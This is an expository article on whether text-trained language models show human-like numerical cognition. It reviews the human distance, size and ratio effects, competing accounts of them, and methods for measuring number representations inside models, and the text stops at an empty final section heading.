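# Do language models trained on text show human-like numerical cognition, and what would count as evidence?

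## How people process numbers, and how a language model stores them

People take longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 1 and 9, even though any adult knows both answers. Psychologists have measured such delays since the 1960s as part of numerical cognition, the study of how people and animals perceive, estimate, compare and calculate with numbers. The usual explanation is that people convert each digit into a rough sense of quantity instead of comparing the digits as symbols, and the quantities for 8 and 9 are easy to confuse.

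A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. If it is trained on text alone, it has no experience of counting apples or measuring lines, and its training data contains the characters "8" and "9" only alongside other characters. Does it still have an internal arrangement that puts 8 near 9 and far from 1, like the one that makes people slower to compare close numbers? The answer depends on what exactly people do with numbers and which parts of a model researchers can measure.

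### Comparing two digits

*Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (Moyer and Landauer, *Nature*, 1967) examines how educated adults tell which of two digits is larger. They might remember which numeral is larger in every pair, count the steps between the two values, or compare two magnitudes as they do when judging physical things. Response times can help distinguish these explanations, because if people simply looked up a stored answer, there would be no reason for them to take longer to compare 5 and 6 than 2 and 9.

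Two psychologists flashed pairs of digits and asked participants to indicate the larger one with a left-hand or right-hand switch. Dehaene (1997) describes the results in *The Number Sense*. People often needed more than half a second to respond. They were quick and accurate when the digits were far apart, such as 2 and 9, but with 5 and 6 they were more than 100 milliseconds slower and made errors in up to one trial in ten. Kunzig, in *A Head for Numbers*, gives a similar figure for 6 and 7 compared with 1 and 9.

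People compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are further apart, which is called the distance effect. Moyer and Landauer's participants also showed a size effect: at a fixed distance, small numbers were easier to compare than large ones. Comparing 1 and 2 was easy, comparing 2 and 3 was a little harder, and comparing 8 and 9 was much harder. Both patterns can be explained by the ratio effect, in which ease depends on the larger number divided by the smaller. This ratio rises as the numbers move apart and falls when both increase by the same amount. It is 2 for the pair (1,2) and only 1.125 for (8,9).

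Measured response times are less regular than these definitions suggest. Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976), in *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, timed students on every pair of digits from 1 to 9 that lay one, two or three apart. When students had to choose the larger digit, their times averaged about 596 milliseconds for pairs one apart, 566 for pairs two apart and 545 for pairs three apart. Each figure includes about 50 milliseconds for the display lamps to light. The times for individual pairs were less regular than these averages. Students took 545 milliseconds for 1 and 2, 637 for 5 and 6, and 590 for 8 and 9, which should have been the slowest pair.

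Part of the reason is probably that 9 was the largest digit in the set, so anyone who saw a 9 could answer without considering the other digit. As *Zero as a semantic boundary* explains, people answer faster when a pair includes a boundary number, which psychologists call the end effect. The wording of the question also affects speed. In another experiment by Banks and colleagues, people took 548 milliseconds to pick the smaller of 2 and 3 and 582 to pick the larger, but 654 to pick the smaller of 7 and 8 and 616 to pick the larger. Psychologists call this the semantic congruity effect. Comparing only (1,2) with (8,9) is therefore an unreliable way to measure the size effect, in people or language models.

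Among the numbers 1 to 9, a pure size effect would also look a little like a distance effect, because the smaller number in a pair tends to be higher when the two numbers are close. It averages 4.5 for pairs one apart, 4 for pairs two apart, and 3.5 for pairs three apart. Banks and colleagues note that some distance effect remains in the human data after accounting for this.

Practice does not remove the distance effect either. Dehaene gave University of Oregon students a very simple version of the task, in which they saw only the digits 1, 4, 6 and 9 and pressed one key for digits above 5 and another for digits below. After 1,600 trials over several days, they were faster overall, but they were still slower on 4 and 6 than on 1 and 9, by as much as before.

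In another of Dehaene's experiments, thirty-five adults judged whether numbers from 31 to 99 were smaller or larger than 65. Their response times rose smoothly as the numbers approached 65. They were slower with 71 than with 79, and slower with 59 than with 51, although the tens digit was enough to answer in each case. Dehaene concluded that people convert the whole numeral into one quantity before they compare it.

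People seem to convert digits to quantities even when the task doesn't require it. They take longer to say that 8 and 9 are different digits than to say that 2 and 9 are, even though they could tell from the shapes alone. The Israeli psychologists Avishai Henik and Joseph Tzelgov asked people which of two digits was printed larger, and people answered more easily when that digit was also the larger number. These findings persuade many psychologists that people automatically process a digit's quantity when they read it.

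### Weber's law and the mental number line

The same regularities appear without symbols. When people see two groups of objects too briefly to count them, most can tell that 50 apples are more than 30 (Barner 2025, *Numerical Cognition*). They find 40 against 30 harder and 35 against 30 nearly impossible, while 100 against 60 is as hard as 50 against 30. Psychologists attribute this ability to a non-verbal approximate number system, which estimates quantities with an error that grows with the quantity. Researchers have documented it in pigeons, mice, fish and monkeys as well as in people. It sharpens with age. Infants can distinguish groups in a ratio of 2 to 1 but struggle with 3 to 2, which most preschool children find easy, and high school students can distinguish 8 to 7.

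The rule behind these ratios is Weber's law, which psychologists first established for physical sensations such as weight:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the starting magnitude, ΔS is the smallest change that a person can detect at a set level of accuracy, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. In Dehaene's example, someone can tell 13 dots from 10 with 90% accuracy, so k is 3/10, or 0.3. The same person needs a difference of 6 to tell a larger set from 20 dots with the same accuracy, so the larger set must have 26. Someone with a smaller Weber fraction can make finer distinctions.

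The mental number line is a hypothesis about what lies behind all this. It holds that people represent numbers as ordered points on a line, usually with the large numbers closer together. The best-known version uses logarithmic compression, in which equal ratios, and not equal differences, lie equal distances apart. If the number n sits at the point ln n (its natural logarithm), then the gap between a and a larger number b is

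ln b − ln a = ln(b/a)

and so depends only on the ratio. An ordinary ruler has even spacing, and there the gap is simply b − a. The two lines make different predictions for the same pairs:

| Pair | Ratio | Gap on a logarithmic line | Gap on an evenly spaced line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| (4,8) | 2 | 0.69 | 4 |
| (8,9) | 1.125 | 0.12 | 1 |
| (1,9) | 9 | 2.20 | 8 |

If a wider gap means an easier comparison, the evenly spaced and logarithmic number lines both produce a distance effect, with (1,9) far easier than (8,9). Only the logarithmic line makes (1,2) and (4,8) equally easy, as the ratio effect requires. The evenly spaced line produces no size effect, because (1,2) is no easier than (8,9). A distance effect alone therefore shows little more than that the numbers are in order, and cannot show that a number line is logarithmic.

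In the mathematical model of Dehaene (2007), a number's position on the line also varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and people make mistakes when the scatters of two numbers overlap. This variation can produce the ratio effect even on an evenly spaced line, if it grows in proportion to the number. For example, if each number's standard deviation is 15% of its size, the gap between 1 and 2 is about 3 times their combined standard deviation, as is the gap between 4 and 8, but the gap between 8 and 9 is only about half of theirs. A logarithmic line with constant scatter produces the same pattern, so the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Anyone who measures the spacing of numbers in another system therefore needs to know about its noise as well.

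Moyer and Landauer themselves fitted their times with an equation that the psychologist A. T. Welford had proposed for judgements of physical magnitudes, as Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, recall. In it, response time grows with

log(larger / (larger − smaller))

This quantity, too, depends only on the ratio. It is the same for (1,2) and (4,8), and about three times as large for (8,9). Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2018) report a correlation of 0.75 between this quantity and the measured times in *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System*, where they argue that digits and dots depend on different systems. The formula therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in the times, which is a good fit for such a simple formula but leaves plenty of room for rival explanations.

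When people estimate how many objects they see, their estimates show milder compression. *Number recognition* reports a study in which participants looked at sheets of Xs and guessed about 40 when there were 50, about 75 for 100, 135 for 200 and 200 for 300. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling would add the same amount to the estimate, but going from 50 to 100 Xs added 35 and going from 100 to 200 added 60. Estimates can therefore be compressed without being logarithmic, and this difference matters a good deal when researchers compare models with people.

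### Small sets, left and right, and three codes

People do not need to estimate very small groups. They can take in up to three or four objects at a glance, almost without error, an ability called subitizing. Beyond that, each further dot takes an adult another 200 to 300 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to say the next number when counting fast. Dehaene examined a patient, Mrs. I, who could not count because a brain injury had left her unable to direct her attention from object to object. She made errors on 8% of trials with three items and 75% of trials with four. Many researchers suspect that a separate system for tracking individual objects handles these small sets. If they are right, the numbers 1 to 3 are poorly suited to testing for the approximate number system.

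People also associate numbers with space. Dehaene and his colleagues found this in a task where people pressed one key for odd digits and another for even ones, so the size of the number was irrelevant. People still responded faster to small numbers with the left key and to large numbers with the right key. The researchers named this the SNARC effect, for "Spatial-Numerical Association of Response Codes". Whether a number counts as small or large depends on the range used in the experiment: people respond to 4 and 5 faster on the right when the digits run from 0 to 5, but faster on the left when they run from 4 to 9. When people cross their hands, they still respond faster to small numbers on the left, even though they are now using their right hand there.

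Its direction seems to come from culture. Among twenty Iranian students who had first learned to read from right to left, those who had lived in France for a long time showed the French pattern, while recent arrivals tended to show the reverse. The sample is small, but it suggests that reading and writing habits can shape how people arrange numbers. This is of some interest when comparing people with language models trained only on text.

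Dehaene's triple-code model, described in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002), is an attempt to explain these abilities together. In this model, the brain represents numbers in three formats. People use a visual code, made of strings of digits, for multi-digit calculation and for telling odd from even. They use a verbal code, made of words, to recall facts learned by rote, such as multiplication tables. They use an analogue quantity code, the number line described earlier, to judge that 9 is smaller than 10 but close to it. The model places this code in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, on both sides.

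The evidence for separate codes comes largely from people who have lost one of them. Two patients who could not read words after a stroke were shown 44 pairs of two-digit numerals. They made errors on 89% and 91% of the pairs when reading them aloud, yet both pointed to the larger number every time. Another patient showed the opposite pattern. He could read and write numbers and still knew that 2 + 2 is 4, but he got 75% of simple subtractions wrong and said that 3 falls midway between 4 and 8. He had no difficulty finding the letter midway between two others, or the day midway between two days of the week.

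That last patient had kept a stock of correct number sentences but lost much of his grasp of the quantities they describe. A language model that correctly completes "nine times nine is" may likewise be drawing on a stock of sentences. Nobody disputes that a language model can handle digits and number words, which are both text, but it is an open question whether training on text also produces something that resembles the quantity code.

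### The parts of a language model

Most current language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. For each stretch of training text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the token that came next in the text more probable.

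Tokenizers split numerals in different ways. Some make every digit a separate token, so 8192 becomes four tokens. Others allow groups of up to three digits, and some older ones keep common numerals whole and split rarer ones at points unrelated to place value. A model may therefore have a single token for 65 or may have to combine the tokens for 6 and 5. The digits 1 to 9 are normally one token each, which makes them convenient to study. The word "three" is a different token from "3", and the model has to learn any connection between them.

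Each token starts out as a list of numerical values called an embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. A stack of layers then recalculates the list, with each layer drawing on the other tokens that the model can use at that point. The result for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 values. The model's representation of 3 therefore varies with the layer and with the sentence around it.

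After its last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into output probabilities that add up to 1. Given the text "The larger of 8 and 9 is", a researcher can compare the logits for "8" and "9". If the logit for "9" is higher by 2, "9" is about 7.4 times as probable as "8" in the model's output.

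A model trained only on this prediction task is called a base model. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, and it is the form most people use in chatbots. The extra training can change a model's answers, and possibly its hidden states, so a result from one form may not hold for the other.

### Measuring number inside a model

A model has no obvious counterpart to the slow response. It runs through the same stack of layers for each token it produces, whether the numbers in the text are 8 and 9 or 1 and 9. Researchers therefore need a substitute, and a common one is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of values point in the same direction. For vectors u and v it is

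cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching values and the bars stand for length. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave several base models short sentences containing a number from 1 to 9, such as "I have a total of 3 apples." They took the hidden state at the number, three-quarters of the way through the layers. They used the cosine similarity between two numbers' hidden states as a stand-in for human response time, following a 2023 study by Shah and colleagues that looked for the distance, size and ratio effects in embeddings. On this reasoning, a model has a distance effect if its vectors for 8 and 9 are more alike than those for 1 and 9. This assumes that greater similarity corresponds to slower responses, which the arithmetic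 does not guarantee.

A probe is a simple statistical model, often a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a property such as a number's magnitude from hidden states. Cosine similarity treats all the values in a hidden state alike, but training a probe gives more weight to the values that help predict the chosen property. Researchers need to test the probe on numbers left out of training, because it can fit the training data without having found a real pattern. With nine digits and one hidden state of 768 values for each, a linear probe can usually fit any nine labels perfectly, including random ones.

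Representational similarity analysis tests the whole pattern of distances at once. The nine digits form 36 pairs, and the researcher checks how well the 36 distances inside the model match those a theory predicts, such as the distances on a logarithmic line or an evenly spaced one. Both theories put 1 close to 2 and far from 9, so both can match the same data fairly well, and the useful evidence is which one matches better.

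These measurements don't show whether the model uses what the researcher has found, but activation patching can test that. Suppose a model reads "The larger of 3 and 7 is" and answers "7". The researcher runs the model on the same text with 9 in place of 3, records the hidden state at the 9, and copies it into the first run at the position of the 3. If the answer changes to "9", the copied state carried information that affects the output. A more specific test copies only the part of the state that a probe has linked to magnitude. If that alone shifts the answer away from "7", it is much stronger evidence that the model relies on magnitude to compare the numbers.

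## What it means to call a model's number processing human-like

Researchers who call a model's handling of numbers human-like may mean any of five things:

1. The model gives the same answers as people. It picks 9 over 8.
2. It shows the same pattern of ease and error. Pairs that slow people down or trip them up also give the model trouble.
3. Its representations have the same structure, such as a line on which large numbers lie closer together.
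4. That structure does the same causal work, so that the model relies on it to decide which number is larger.
5. The structure arose in the same way as it does in people.

The claims generally get stronger down the list, and good evidence for one can leave the next wide open.

Correct answers alone do not show that a model processes numbers as people do. People take longer to compare numbers that are close together, a pattern called the distance effect, but a pocket calculator handles 8 and 9 as easily as 1 and 9. Language models can behave much like the calculator. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a search for the distance effect in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, using the model's confidence in place of response time. When GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals, its confidence generally rose with the difference in size. When it compared two numbers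 directly, it was too confident in the right answer for any effect to show.

The most capable language models now compare ordinary numbers almost without error. This supports the claim about answers but none of the other four claims. It also makes the models' pattern of mistakes harder to compare with people's, because there are so few mistakes to study.

A system can also show the human pattern without the structure that psychologists usually infer from it. In 2005, Verguts, Fias and Stevens published a small neural network that compares digits. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova explain in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (2016) that the network's numbers are evenly spaced and equally noisy, so it has no compressed number line. It still produces a distance effect, and it produces a size effect if small numbers appear more often than large ones in its training.

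The structure may also be present but have little effect on what a model does. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports tests of two openly available models, Llama and Mistral. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. But altering hidden states in the later layers, where the spacing was clearest, had no detectable effect on the models' comparisons, while altering them in earlier layers did. Both models also had logarithmic spacing for quantities of time and space, yet they did no better than chance at comparing them. A model can therefore have the structure without giving the right answers, so the items on the list need not be met in order.

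A model can process numbers as humans do without having learned to do so in the same way. For example, a programmer could write Dehaene's model of the number line in a few lines of code. The program's number line would produce a ratio effect, but the programmer would have put it there, so the program would not have acquired its sense of number as an infant does. A language model does learn, but it learns from words, whereas infants can distinguish quantities before they know any words.

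### The usual argument

Claims about structure often rest on evidence about patterns. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People show distance, size and ratio effects when they compare numbers.
2. A compressed mental number line causes these effects in people.
3. The model shows the same effects.
4. Therefore the model has a compressed number line.

Hu and colleagues write that the three effects in humans "collectively imply a core representational structure for number", namely a logarithmically compressed line. They then note that Shah and colleagues found the effects in language models' embeddings. A reader could easily infer that the models represent number the same way.

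People show the effects on average, but the evidence is weaker for individuals. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, tested 44 people on pairs of digits and pairs of dot arrays. Everyone showed a significant distance effect with both digits and dots. For the size effect, 43 people showed a significant effect with dots, but only 25 did with digits.

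The size effect was even rarer among another 33 people, who judged whether two-digit numerals were above or below 55. Only six showed it. The size effect predicts slower responses above 55, where the ratios are closer to 1. People were slower above 55 with dots (815 milliseconds against 743), but slightly faster with numerals (556 against 568). Response times for numerals did show one sign of compression, changing more steeply with distance below 55 than above it. A model that shows a distance effect but no size effect may therefore resemble many people.

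Whether a model "shows the same effects" depends on the task and on what the researcher measures in place of response time. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports how accurately language models compared items in an ordered series. When the models used orders learned in training, they were more accurate for items six places apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and dimension, the same direction as in humans. When they had to learn the order from the prompt, 15 of 22 models were less accurate for the distant items. One of these tests alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the models are human-like.

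### Inferring a cause from its effects

Suppose all three premises hold. The conclusion still does not follow, because the argument has this form:

If a system has a compressed number line, it shows the effects. This model shows them, so it has a compressed number line.

Inferring that a model processes numbers as people do because its behaviour matches theirs is what logicians call affirming the consequent. The inference fails whenever something else could produce the same behaviour. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) illustrates the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that have identical faces, one run by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock reveals nothing about the cogs in the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the fact that different mechanisms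 can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

Guest and Martin take their examples from research that compares neural networks with brain scans and behaviour. They find that researchers often reason from a rule such as "if the model correlates with human data, then the model does what humans do". An argument from this rule to human likeness is formally valid, but the rule is false. The defensible rule is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Under that rule, a human-like model must correlate with human data, but other models may too.

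They also point out a double standard. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network label a panda as a gibbon. If a match with human behavior counts as evidence that a network is human-like, this kind of mismatch should count as evidence against it. Instead, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs more adjustment.

It would be unfair to hold scientists to deductive standards, though, and Guest and Martin say that they do not recommend deductive rules for problems of induction. Finding the predicted effects can make a number line more probable without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

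odds of a line after the finding = odds before × P(effects | line) / P(effects | no line)

Suppose that models with a compressed number line show distance and size effects 95% of the time, and models without one show them 80% of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, finding the effects raises the probability that a model has such a line only to 54%. If models without a line showed the effects just 10% of the time, the same finding would raise it to about 90%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows that the strength of the evidence depends largely on how easily something other than a number line produces these effects. Psychologists have debated that question about people for years.

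### What causes the effects in people

The argument depends on the difference between symbolic and non-symbolic number. An array of dots is non-symbolic. People perceive roughly how many dots there are, and they find neighbouring quantities hard to tell apart. Digits and number words are symbols that stand for exact, separate values. *Processing symbolic magnitude information conveyed by number words and by scalar adjectives* explains that some researchers think these cultural inventions reuse the older system for perceiving quantity.

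Both sides in the main dispute accept that the approximate number system handles dots, but they disagree about digits. The traditional view, which *On the Difference Between Numerosity Processing and Number Processing* calls the mapping account, is that adults also use this system to compare digits. The main evidence is that digits and dots produce similar effects.

Krajcsi and his colleagues propose instead that people store digits in a network, much as they store words, and that the two effects have separate causes. In their account, the size effect arises because people encounter small numbers more often and so process them faster. The distance effect comes from associations between digits and the ideas "small" and "large". Comparing 1 and 9 is easy because 1 is strongly associated with "small" and 9 with "large". Comparing 8 and 9 is harder because both are associated with "large".

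The network of Verguts, Fias and Stevens has a unit for each number, and each number also slightly activates the neighbouring units. These units connect to the responses, and training makes the connection to "larger" stronger for larger numbers. The distance effect comes from these connections, not from the overlap between neighbouring numbers. According to *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety*, the size effect arises in the same network because the frequencies of numbers in training shape these connections.

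Some independent evidence supports placing the distance effect at the response stage. Van Opstal, Gevers and colleagues (2008) compared it with priming, in which seeing one number speeds up the response to a nearby number that follows. Priming is a more direct sign that two representations overlap. Using numbers and letters, they found that the two effects do not always occur together, and concluded that a distance effect in comparison tasks does not imply overlapping representations. In *Distance in Motion*, researchers tracked people's hands as they reached for a response. The closer a number was to 5, the more the hand curved towards the wrong answer, even when the researchers swapped the sides of the responses. That fits competition between responses better than a direct link between positions on the number line and positions in space.

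Ordinary digits make it hard to choose between the accounts, because their frequency, associations and value are all correlated. Krajcsi and colleagues had 18 students compare every pair of digits from 1 to 9. Moyer and Landauer's ratio formula explained 88% of the variation in average response times, and a formula that combined distance with frequency explained 89%, which was too close to show which account was right.

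They then taught other students nine unfamiliar symbols for the numbers 1 to 9. One group saw all the symbols equally often in the comparison task and showed a distance effect but no detectable size effect. Another group saw the symbols for small numbers more often, as in everyday life, and the size effect appeared. If the size effect came from the ratios of the numbers, it should have appeared in both groups.

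### An experiment with a gap in the numbers

Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, separated value from association by teaching students new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 only. The students practised until they made errors on fewer than 5% of trials, then chose the larger of two symbols 450 times.

The values 3 and 7 are four apart, but in this task their symbols differ no more than other neighbouring symbols in how often they are the larger of a pair. The symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 are the larger in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their pairs, so each step is 20 percentage points. If people compare values, they should find 3 against 7 about as easy as other pairs four apart, but if they rely on associations with "larger" and "smaller", they should find it as hard as 2 against 3.

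The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each account explained in three groups of students. The last group compared the ordinary digits 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9.

| Group | Measure | Value | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols, 19 students | Response time | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| | Errors | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| New symbols, 32 students | Response time | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| | Errors | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary digits, 20 students | Response time | 0.75 | 0.92 |
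| | Errors | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Association explained response times better than value did in every group, and for about 77% of the students across the three groups. The errors were less clear. Value explained them better in the second group, and the difference was not significant in the first. Krajcsi and Kojouharova give more weight to response times, which are a finer measure when people make few mistakes, but they leave open whether value plays some part in the errors.

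The students may have treated the new symbols as a list of six items and ignored their values. Krajcsi and Kojouharova reply that in the 2016 experiment the new symbols primed ordinary digits. That evidence is weak, because the priming effect on response times fell just short of significance in the group that saw the symbols equally often. The group that saw ordinary digits provides better evidence, because those students had known for most of their lives how far 7 is from 3, and their response times still followed the associations within the task.

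Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, got a different result when they repeated the design with arrays of 5, 10, 15, 35, 40 and 45 dots. Value explained 62% of the variation in response times and association 44%, and value explained the data better for all 28 participants. The gap between 15 and 35 affected responses according to its full numerical size. In another experiment, how often each array appeared slightly changed the size effect but never removed or reversed it. The same kind of task thus seems to draw on different processes for dots and digits, although both produce what looks like a ratio effect.

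### The case for a shared sense of quantity

Defenders of the analogue account can cite evidence from tasks that don't require people to say which number is larger. Marlair, Crollen and Lochy (2022), in *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect*, showed 23 people six images a second while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The images showed the same number, such as 2, in a random mixture of digits, words, dot patterns and hands with raised fingers, except that every fifth image showed a different number. The brain's response to the change averaged 0.38 microvolts when the new number was far from the first, such as 8, and 0.21 when it was close, such as 3. People with a larger distance effect in the brain also tended to have a larger one in a separate comparison task.

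This finding is hard to explain if the distance effect arises only when people choose a response. It is weaker evidence that digits rely on the system for estimating dots, because the dot patterns were the familiar ones found on dice. People learn those patterns, and the finger signs, much as they learn symbols. In an exploratory analysis, the brain-imaging study *Symbols Are Special* found no significant overlap between the regions that respond to distance for symbolic numbers and those that do for non-symbolic numbers.

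A more recent result is the most favorable to the analogue account. If both effects come from the ratio between the numbers, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur and colleagues found this for dots, with a correlation of −0.81 (negative because response times fall with distance and rise with size). For digits the correlation was only −0.19 and not significant, as the rival account predicts. But among the 25 people who individually showed both effects with digits, it was −0.71, nearly as strong as for dots. Perhaps some people compare digits by their approximate quantities, while others no longer need to.

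That would be a sensible compromise, but 25 people selected by their results are weak evidence for it. Garsmeur and colleagues warn that their measure of the size effect had low reliability, and that a general factor such as processing speed could strengthen both effects in the same people. They still conclude that most of their participants did not use the approximate number system to compare symbols.

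The claim that a compressed number line causes the effects in people is well supported for dots but doubtful for digits, which are what a text-trained model has to work with. If the associative account is right, a model could compare digits as people do without a number line. It would need stronger links between large numbers and "larger", and more experience with small numbers.

Text might give people and models some of the same associations. In *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between word vectors for different digits, using a program trained on about 11 billion words of Italian. When 55 Italian students compared digits, these distances predicted their response times better than the numerical differences did, but predicted their accuracy no better. The numerical difference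 is a somewhat weak baseline, because it treats 2 and 3 the same as 8 and 9. A ratio formula would have been a harder test. The correlation also doesn't show that the students' associations came from reading, since texts reflect what their writers already know about numbers.

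## Linking a model's internal measurements to human behaviour

A language model does the same amount of computation for every pair of digits, so a researcher looking for the distance effect has to measure something other than time. The researcher also needs a linking hypothesis, which states how that measurement corresponds to human response time. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah et al., 2023) gives the linking hypothesis for the cosine measure, which is that the more similar the vectors for two numbers are, the slower the comparison.

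No prediction about behaviour follows from a representation alone. The argument needs two premises:

If the model represents numbers on a compressed line and the chosen measure tracks difficulty, the measure will show distance, size and ratio effects.

If the effects do not appear, at least one premise is false, but the result does not show which. The model may have no compressed number line, or it may have one that the measure does not detect. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

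A match with human behaviour is ambiguous too, because a wrong rule for linking representation to behaviour can compensate for a wrong representation. An evenly spaced number line produces a size effect if ease of comparison depends on the gap divided by the larger number rather than on the gap alone. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the results can make almost any ordered representation look human.

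### Similarity, accuracy and confidence

With cosine similarity, the rule is

predicted response time = a + b × cos(u, v), with b above 0

where u and v are the hidden states for the two numbers. This assumes that everything in the hidden state contributes to the difficulty of the comparison. But a hidden state may also carry information about whether a number is even or how common it is. If that information dominates, 2 and 8 could have more similar vectors than 2 and 3, even though the model compares them using a small part of the vector that puts 8 far from 2.

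Noise is a further problem. A person's sense of a quantity varies from one occasion to the next, but a model computes essentially the same vectors each time it processes the same text. It may therefore reliably distinguish two numbers whose vectors have a similarity of 0.999.

Researchers can also ask a model to rate how similar 3 and 7 are on a scale from 0 to 1, then treat 1 minus the rating as the distance between the numbers. This assumes that the rating draws on the same representation as a comparison would. A model might instead rate 4 and 8 as similar because both are even. It might also produce ratings that fit a number line because people have written so much about number lines.

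Comparing a model's accuracy with human response times assumes that the pairs that slow people down also make models err. This is reasonable, because people also make more errors on those pairs. But a model that is right 99% of the time makes about one error in 100 differently worded versions of a pair, which is too few to rank the 36 pairs of digits by difficulty. In weaker models, the errors may have nothing to do with quantity. If a model tends to pick the second number as the larger, "8 and 9" will look easy and "9 and 1" hard. Presenting every pair in both orders removes that bias, but not others.

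The gap between the logits of the two answers is still informative when every answer is right:

gap = logit(larger) − logit(smaller) = ln(p(larger) / p(smaller))

The assumption here is that a wide gap corresponds to a fast response. This has some support outside numerical tasks. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, cites a study of logic problems in which models had wider gaps on the items that people answered faster. With digits, the measure could mislead if a model tends to produce "1", a very common token, regardless of the question. That would narrow the gap for 1 and 9 and make one of the easiest pairs look hard.

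Entropy measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Hick's law, the finding that people take longer to choose as their uncertainty about the options grows, links entropy to response time. However, a model that gives "9" and "nine" a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, even though both answers name the same number as the larger one. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability near 100% has an entropy near 0.

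Entropy is also hard to interpret in a model that has learned from human choices. Centaur, for example, is a version of Llama trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that its close fit to human answers is unsurprising, because it was trained to match them. The same reasoning applies to its entropy. People tend to disagree on items they find hard, so a model that has learned how people's answers divide will have high entropy on those items, however it arrives at its own answer.

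### Layers as a substitute for time

Although the number of layers is fixed, a model's answer can emerge early or late in the stack. To see when, researchers use a method called the logit lens, which takes the hidden state at an earlier layer and applies the model's final step to it, turning it into a score for every token. At each layer ℓ they can then compute

Δ(ℓ) = ln p(correct answer) − ln p(incorrect answer)

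The answer settles at the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero. Using this layer as a measure assumes that later layers correspond to later moments in human thought. It also assumes that the final step can decode the earlier layers. If a middle layer holds the answer in a different format, the answer will seem to settle late even though that layer already contained it.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested whether a model's internal measurements predict human behaviour. They used 18 open base language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two open image classifiers. The six domains, none of them numerical, were recalling capital cities, choosing between two possible capitals, categorising animals, gender stereotypes about occupations, syllogisms, and recognising objects in distorted images.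 The gender items had no human data, so they appear only in the first of the two experiments.

That experiment looked at questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is much better known. Besides the settling layer, the researchers computed a "change of mind" score, which starts from m, the lowest value that Δ reaches at any layer. If m is zero or more, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

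change of mind = min(0, Δ at the last layer) − m

A model whose Δ falls to −3 in the middle layers and ends at +2 therefore scores 3.

On items with a tempting wrong answer, the models' answers generally settled later. Change-of-mind scores were also generally higher, except on the gender items and syllogisms. In the capital-recall task, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one later. Across all layers, the smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city and the largest Llama the correct one.

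The second experiment tested whether these differences add any information beyond the final output. The human data included accuracy, response times, how often people pressed backspace and how far their mouse strayed towards the wrong option. For each of these, the researchers fitted a statistical model using four properties of the final layer: its entropy, the rank and log probability of the correct answer, and Δ. They then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and checked whether the fit improved.

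It often did, and the results were similar for images and when the baseline came from a middle layer. Many other combinations explained almost none of the variation in human behaviour. Larger models tended to predict people better on syllogisms and on choosing between two capitals, but worse on animal categories.

This is decent evidence that a model's processing on the way to an answer contains information about human difficulty that the answer itself does not. The study counts any Bayes factor above 1 as an improvement, while researchers usually look for at least 3, so the evidence is weaker than it may sound. Difficulty may also have different sources in the two kinds of task. Chicago competes with Springfield because it is famous, whereas 9 supposedly competes with 8 because it is close in value. The same test would be easy to run on all 36 pairs of digits, but many pairs would tie in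 the smallest GPT-2 because it has only 12 layers.

### Reasoning tokens as a substitute for time

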